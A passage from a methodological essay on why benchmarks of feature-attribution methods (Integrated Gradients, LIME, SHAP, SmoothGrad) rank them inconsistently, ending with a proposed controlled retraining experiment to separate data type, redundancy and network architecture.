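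The change between the two tables is also smaller than the ranks "first" and "fourth" suggest. Katakam reports how much each score varied over four runs, which gives a standard error for each difference. Integrated Gradients led LIME by 0.0011 on Adult, or about one standard error, while LIME led by 0.0070 on Credit, or about 2.8 standard errors. The two methods therefore seem to be tied on Adult, with LIME moderately ahead on Credit, where accuracy was a poor measure.

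### Why none of these comparisons isolates data type

The photograph study and the brain study differ in the number of features, number of classes, fill value, network, competing methods and test set size. They may also differ in how they treat signs and in the scope of the ranking. Adult and Credit allow a more controlled comparison because Katakam used the same procedure for both, but both datasets are tabular, so comparing them can't show the effect of data type.

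*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests the same methods on both tables and images, although without retraining. The two practical tasks are finding which feature to change to get a different prediction and spotting features that the model shouldn't rely on. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, on both types of data. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tasks. The weakness of Integrated Gradients on these tasks therefore wasn't specific to images.

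The evidence suggests that the rankings conflict for several reasons. Integrated Gradients did worse than random on photographs because of signed ranking. Much of its change in rank between the two tables is due to chance. Its success on brain scans could come from the network, the small number of methods compared or the data. If data type itself matters, redundancy is the most plausible reason, but none of these studies varied redundancy in a test with retraining.

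### An experiment that would

To isolate data type, a researcher could generate rows of 1,024 columns and give the same rows to a network as a flat table, as a 32 × 32 picture, or as 32 measurements in each of 32 hours. The layout makes no difference to a fully connected network, because nothing in its design specifies which columns are neighbours. If the ranking of explainers changes when she switches to a convolutional or recurrent network, the architecture must be the cause, because the data contain the same information.

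The software of Liu and colleagues can generate such rows with any chosen correlations. She could divide the columns into groups of eight, with a correlation of 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 within each group, and place each group's columns next to each other in the picture and in time. The groups would imitate neighbouring pixels, consecutive hours and related columns of a table. The other choices would stay the same throughout:

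| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Methods | Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, LIME, SHAP |
| Fill value | Column average, also used as the baseline |
| Rankings | Fixed and per-sample, by signed score and by size |
| Random controls | Random columns, and random whole groups |
| Removal levels | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five retrainings each |
| Test set | 10,000 rows |

For LIME and SHAP, she would increase the number of samples until two runs on the same rows gave nearly the same ranking. If the retrained models differ on 10% of the 10,000 test rows, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about 0.3 points. Gaps chosen separately for each sample could still reveal the label, so she should repeat part of the experiment with fill values drawn from the known distribution of each column given the others.

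The researcher also needs to know some columns that the explained network doesn't use. A simple way to ensure this is to multiply half of the columns in each group by zero before they reach that network's first layer. A faithful explainer must then give those columns a score of zero, but the retrained networks can still use them. If a faithful explainer's ROAR score gets worse relative to the others as the correlation rises, the change measures how much redundancy harms its score.

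This design requires 6,600 retrained networks, because it combines 22 rankings, including the controls, with five removal levels, five retrainings, four correlations and three types of network. If each network took as long to train as those in *AGOP-IxG*, training them all would take about 230 hours on one GPU.

If the ranking of the explainers changes with the correlation on all three networks, redundancy is a real cause. If it changes only between networks, architecture is the better explanation. If it hardly changes, published results probably conflict because of choices that this experiment holds constant. The next step would be to test the same settings on real tables, hospital records, brain scans and photographs, leaving out fixed rankings for the photographs.

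A much quicker first step would be to rerun the two-hour brain benchmark of Vidya and colleagues with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad added, ranking connections by both signed and absolute score. This would show whether Integrated Gradients still ranks first when compared with the methods that ranked highest on photographs.
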